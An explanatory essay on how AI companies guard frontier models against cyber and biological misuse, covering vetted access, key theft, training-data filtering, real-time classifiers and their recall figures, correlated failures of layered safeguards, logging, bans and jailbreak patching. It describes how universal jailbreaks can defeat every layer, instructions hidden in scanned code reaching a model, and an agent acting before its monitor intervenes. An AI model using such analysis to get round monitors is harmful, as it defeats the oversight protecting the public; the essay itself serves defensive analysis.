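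Stolen accounts are a proven danger. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties worked for a month using stolen keys. Anthropic makes organisations with Defense Access replace their keys at least every seven days, so a thief would have to steal new ones about four times to work for that long. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access. Its software enforces the limit on keys, but Anthropic relies on organisations to attest that they have some other protections, such as background checks on staff.

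An insider can misuse the model without a false identity or a stolen key. If one approved user in 10,000 would do so (an invented figure), ten organisations with 75 users each would have about a 7% chance of including such a person. A thousand organisations of that size would include seven or eight on average. Vetting therefore becomes a weaker protection as a programme grows, unless the company also monitors what its trusted users do.

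Monitoring should work better for these users than for the public. The company knows who they are and what work they said they would do, so it can notice when a hospital's security team starts studying power stations. A ban also does them more damage, because they can't simply open another account.

### Who is left out

Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. But when it launched Mythos 5.1 in September, it could offer the model only to a set of US organisations while it worked with the government to expand access. An electricity company outside the US that wants Specialized Access needs a review involving the US government, which may be reluctant or slow to approve access.

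The rules also favour established firms. Independent researchers, even skilled ones, can use Defense Access to check reported flaws but not to get help writing exploits. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. Even an approved firm needs separate permission to use Claude for its clients. Each rule is a reasonable way to keep out impostors, but some of the people excluded protect organisations that can't afford a large security company.

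Defenders who don't qualify for a restricted model can still benefit from products built on it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software. It lets some approved firms build products in which customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Customers can't type a jailbreak into these products, but instructions hidden in the scanned code might still reach the model.

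Biologists waited longer for access than security teams. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including many harmless ones. By September Anthropic had cut false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions by 85%, but Fable still passed research questions to an Opus model. The access programme for life scientists had enrolled only its first participants. By November researchers could apply to use Mythos 5.2.

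### Removing the capability

A jailbreak can't draw out a capability that a model lacks, so a company that completely removed a dangerous capability would not need robust safeguards for it. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from its training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

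Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.5 percentage points higher than its predecessor. Moonshot's removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The model failed about twice as many of the tasks as a result, which makes the removal worth doing. But an attacker with the filtered version would still have a far better tool than the previous Kimi, so removal on this scale can't replace robust safeguards.

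The modest effect fits the view of Casper and colleagues that filtering training data is more promising for biology than for hacking. A model that can read unfamiliar code, work out what it does and notice mistakes already has many of the skills a hacker needs, and removing those skills would also make it bad at programming.

Dangerous biological knowledge may also be hard to separate from general biology. Anthropic tested how well its models could predict whether a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using a simple virus that delivers gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than AI models designed specifically for work on proteins, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task. A company can delete documents about a dangerous virus from the training data, but a capable model may still work out some of the same things from general biology.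 If the model can search the web, it may also find the missing facts there.

A company that removes a dangerous skill from a hosted model also can't offer that skill to a vaccine researcher with a good reason to use it, unless it trains a second model. The Fable and Mythos design avoids this problem, but only by leaving the skill in the public version.

### Blocking answers as the model writes them

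OpenAI monitors GPT-5.6 in several stages. In Sol and Terra, the two larger versions, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text while a separate check examines it, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. In all versions, a fast classifier also looks for conversations about hacking or biological and chemical weapons. It passes these to a slower model, which compares the answer with a list of specific dangers and can block it.

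OpenAI measured the system's recall, the share of harmful examples it flags. The last column of the table shows what overall recall would be if the checks on requests and answers failed independently, assuming the system catches an example when either check flags it.

| Field | Recall on requests | Recall on answers | Overall recall | Overall recall if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
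| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

In cybersecurity, checking both requests and answers caught barely more harmful examples than checking answers alone. Together, the two checks missed 19.4% of harmful examples, compared with the 5.1% they would have missed if their errors had been independent. If OpenAI used the same examples for all three measurements, the two checks mostly missed the same cases.

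These figures don't measure the share of real attacks the monitor stops. OpenAI deliberately built a difficult test from borderline conversations with real users, cases its investigators particularly wanted to catch, and synthetic examples of misuse it had not yet seen, so ordinary misuse may be easier to detect. But attackers can adapt to the monitor, as UK AISI's testers did, and a fixed set of examples doesn't test for that. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every conversation would score 100%.

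OpenAI reported a separate early result for the more advanced biological threats it expects future models to make possible. The safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts red-teamers used when attempting six tasks related to those threats.

Real-time blocking can't replace robust safeguards, because it is one of the safeguards a universal jailbreak must defeat in order to work.

### Layers that fail together

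If three layers of protection each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get through. But if one technique defeats all three, they may miss the same attacks, and up to 10% get through. An attacker who has that technique can get through every time.

Most real systems probably fall between those extremes, but even a small shared weakness can undo most of the benefit. Suppose that 2% of attacks use a technique that fools every layer. For each layer to miss 10% overall, it must miss about 8.2% of the remaining attacks. If those other misses are independent, the total that gets through three layers is

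0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

or about 2.05%, which is 20 times the figure for fully independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 2.00%. With no shared weakness, a fourth layer would have cut the share from 0.1% to 0.01%.

A new layer therefore helps most if it relies on information that the other layers don't use. OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. An identity check differs even more because it relies on documents such as passports, so a cleverly written prompt doesn't help a user pass it.

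Extra layers of safeguards can still help when their failures overlap. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best models combined trained refusals with outer safeguards and refused more than 90% of high-risk biology prompts. Without the outer safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally gave potentially hazardous information. But SecureBio used a fixed set of prompts, so its test doesn't show how well the combination would work against someone determined to defeat it.

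### Records and bans

Because attackers can spread a project across several sessions or accounts, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. It says that it doesn't train models on these records, that it logs every time an employee looks at them, and that it deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases.

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let another company keep their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software searches the records for signs of serious misuse and sends warnings directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

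This should work well if someone has stolen the customer's keys or an employee is misusing the model, because the customer wants to stop both. It is much less useful if the customer is the attacker. The announcement doesn't explain what Anthropic would do about a customer that ignored its warnings.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that also looks for patterns across related interactions, but sends the company a narrowly defined warning without the conversation. OpenAI would learn about a suspicious customer but have less evidence for deciding whether to ban them.

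From September 2026, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without any data retention until its replacement system was ready, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* continues the exemption. Real-time classifiers can still check these customers' requests, but Anthropic argues that checking each interaction and then discarding the data is not enough. The exemption may be a reasonable risk for a well-run bank, but Anthropic has also warned about the theft of business customers' keys.

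When OpenAI finds a suspicious account, it can have software or staff review it more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. Companies that build apps on OpenAI's models can label each user's traffic, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. But bans work best when the company has checked users' identities, because a banned user who can open another account loses very little.

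### Quick repairs

Companies can also limit how long a jailbreak works. Anthropic runs bug bounties and has said it is creating a team to watch its channels for jailbreak reports at all hours. It trained a classifier against the technique in the Amazon report within 18 days of the government's order. A repair like this protects against later attempts, but earlier users still have the information they obtained.

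Repairs and monitoring only work if the safeguards hold long enough for the company to notice an attack. If a jailbreak takes three weeks to develop, the company has that long to spot the failed attempts, but an attacker who needs only ten minutes may finish before anyone looks. Good monitoring can therefore justify lowering the minimum effort a jailbreak must require, but not removing that minimum.

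### Slow attacks and single answers

Late detection helps more when harm builds up over repeated use than when a single answer is enough to cause it. If a thief uses a jailbroken model to rob one company a week, and the AI company notices and bans the thief after two weeks, there are two victims in the year instead of 52. But if a skilled scientist needs one missing step to make a dangerous pathogen and gets it in the first conversation, a ban two weeks later won't stop the scientist from making it.

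A monitor is also more likely to block someone in time if they need several harmful answers. If GPT-5.6's monitor missed 19.4% of real hacking requests and each miss were independent, someone who needed one harmful answer would get it without being blocked 19.4% of the time, while someone who needed five would get them all only about 0.03% of the time. Both would usually succeed if they had a technique that reliably defeats the monitor.

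OpenAI argues that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated help. That is plausible if the person is a beginner, but the argument is less reassuring if they are an expert who already knows most of the process.

Some cyberattacks are also too fast for later review to stop, such as the three-hour takeover of a victim's cloud systems that Anthropic reported. A model might write a working exploit in a single session, and the attacker would then have a copy and no longer need the model.

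OpenAI warns that Astra could take a harmful action before the monitor for unauthorised behaviour intervenes, even though the monitor runs at the same time as the model. For some requests made through OpenAI's API, the monitor also can't link separate steps into one sequence or pause the conversation automatically.

Monitoring can make up for some weakness to jailbreaks when the misuse is theft, fraud or a long hacking campaign, because stopping the attacker early prevents most of the damage. When a single answer could cause irreversible harm, monitoring isn't enough, and the company has to block the answer before the user sees it, keep the user from reaching the model, or make sure the model lacks the information.

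### Copies that nobody can recall

Almost none of these measures work on an open-weight model, because the developer can't vet or monitor users or make them install a fix. Only the removal of dangerous knowledge still applies once someone downloads the model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81% score shows how much hacking ability can remain even before anyone tries to restore what was removed.

Public access to a hosted model may also help others build an unrestricted one. Anthropic worries that competitors could train a model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation, and release it without adequate safeguards. It has therefore made Fable 5.1 harder to distil, but restricting a model to vetted organisations leaves far fewer opportunities for distillation.

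Restricting access to a hosted model works only until attackers can download an equally capable one. In autumn 2026, downloadable models were about six to seven months behind hosted ones at hacking. Once attackers have such a model, the vetted defenders' head start protects only the organisations that have installed the defenders' fixes.
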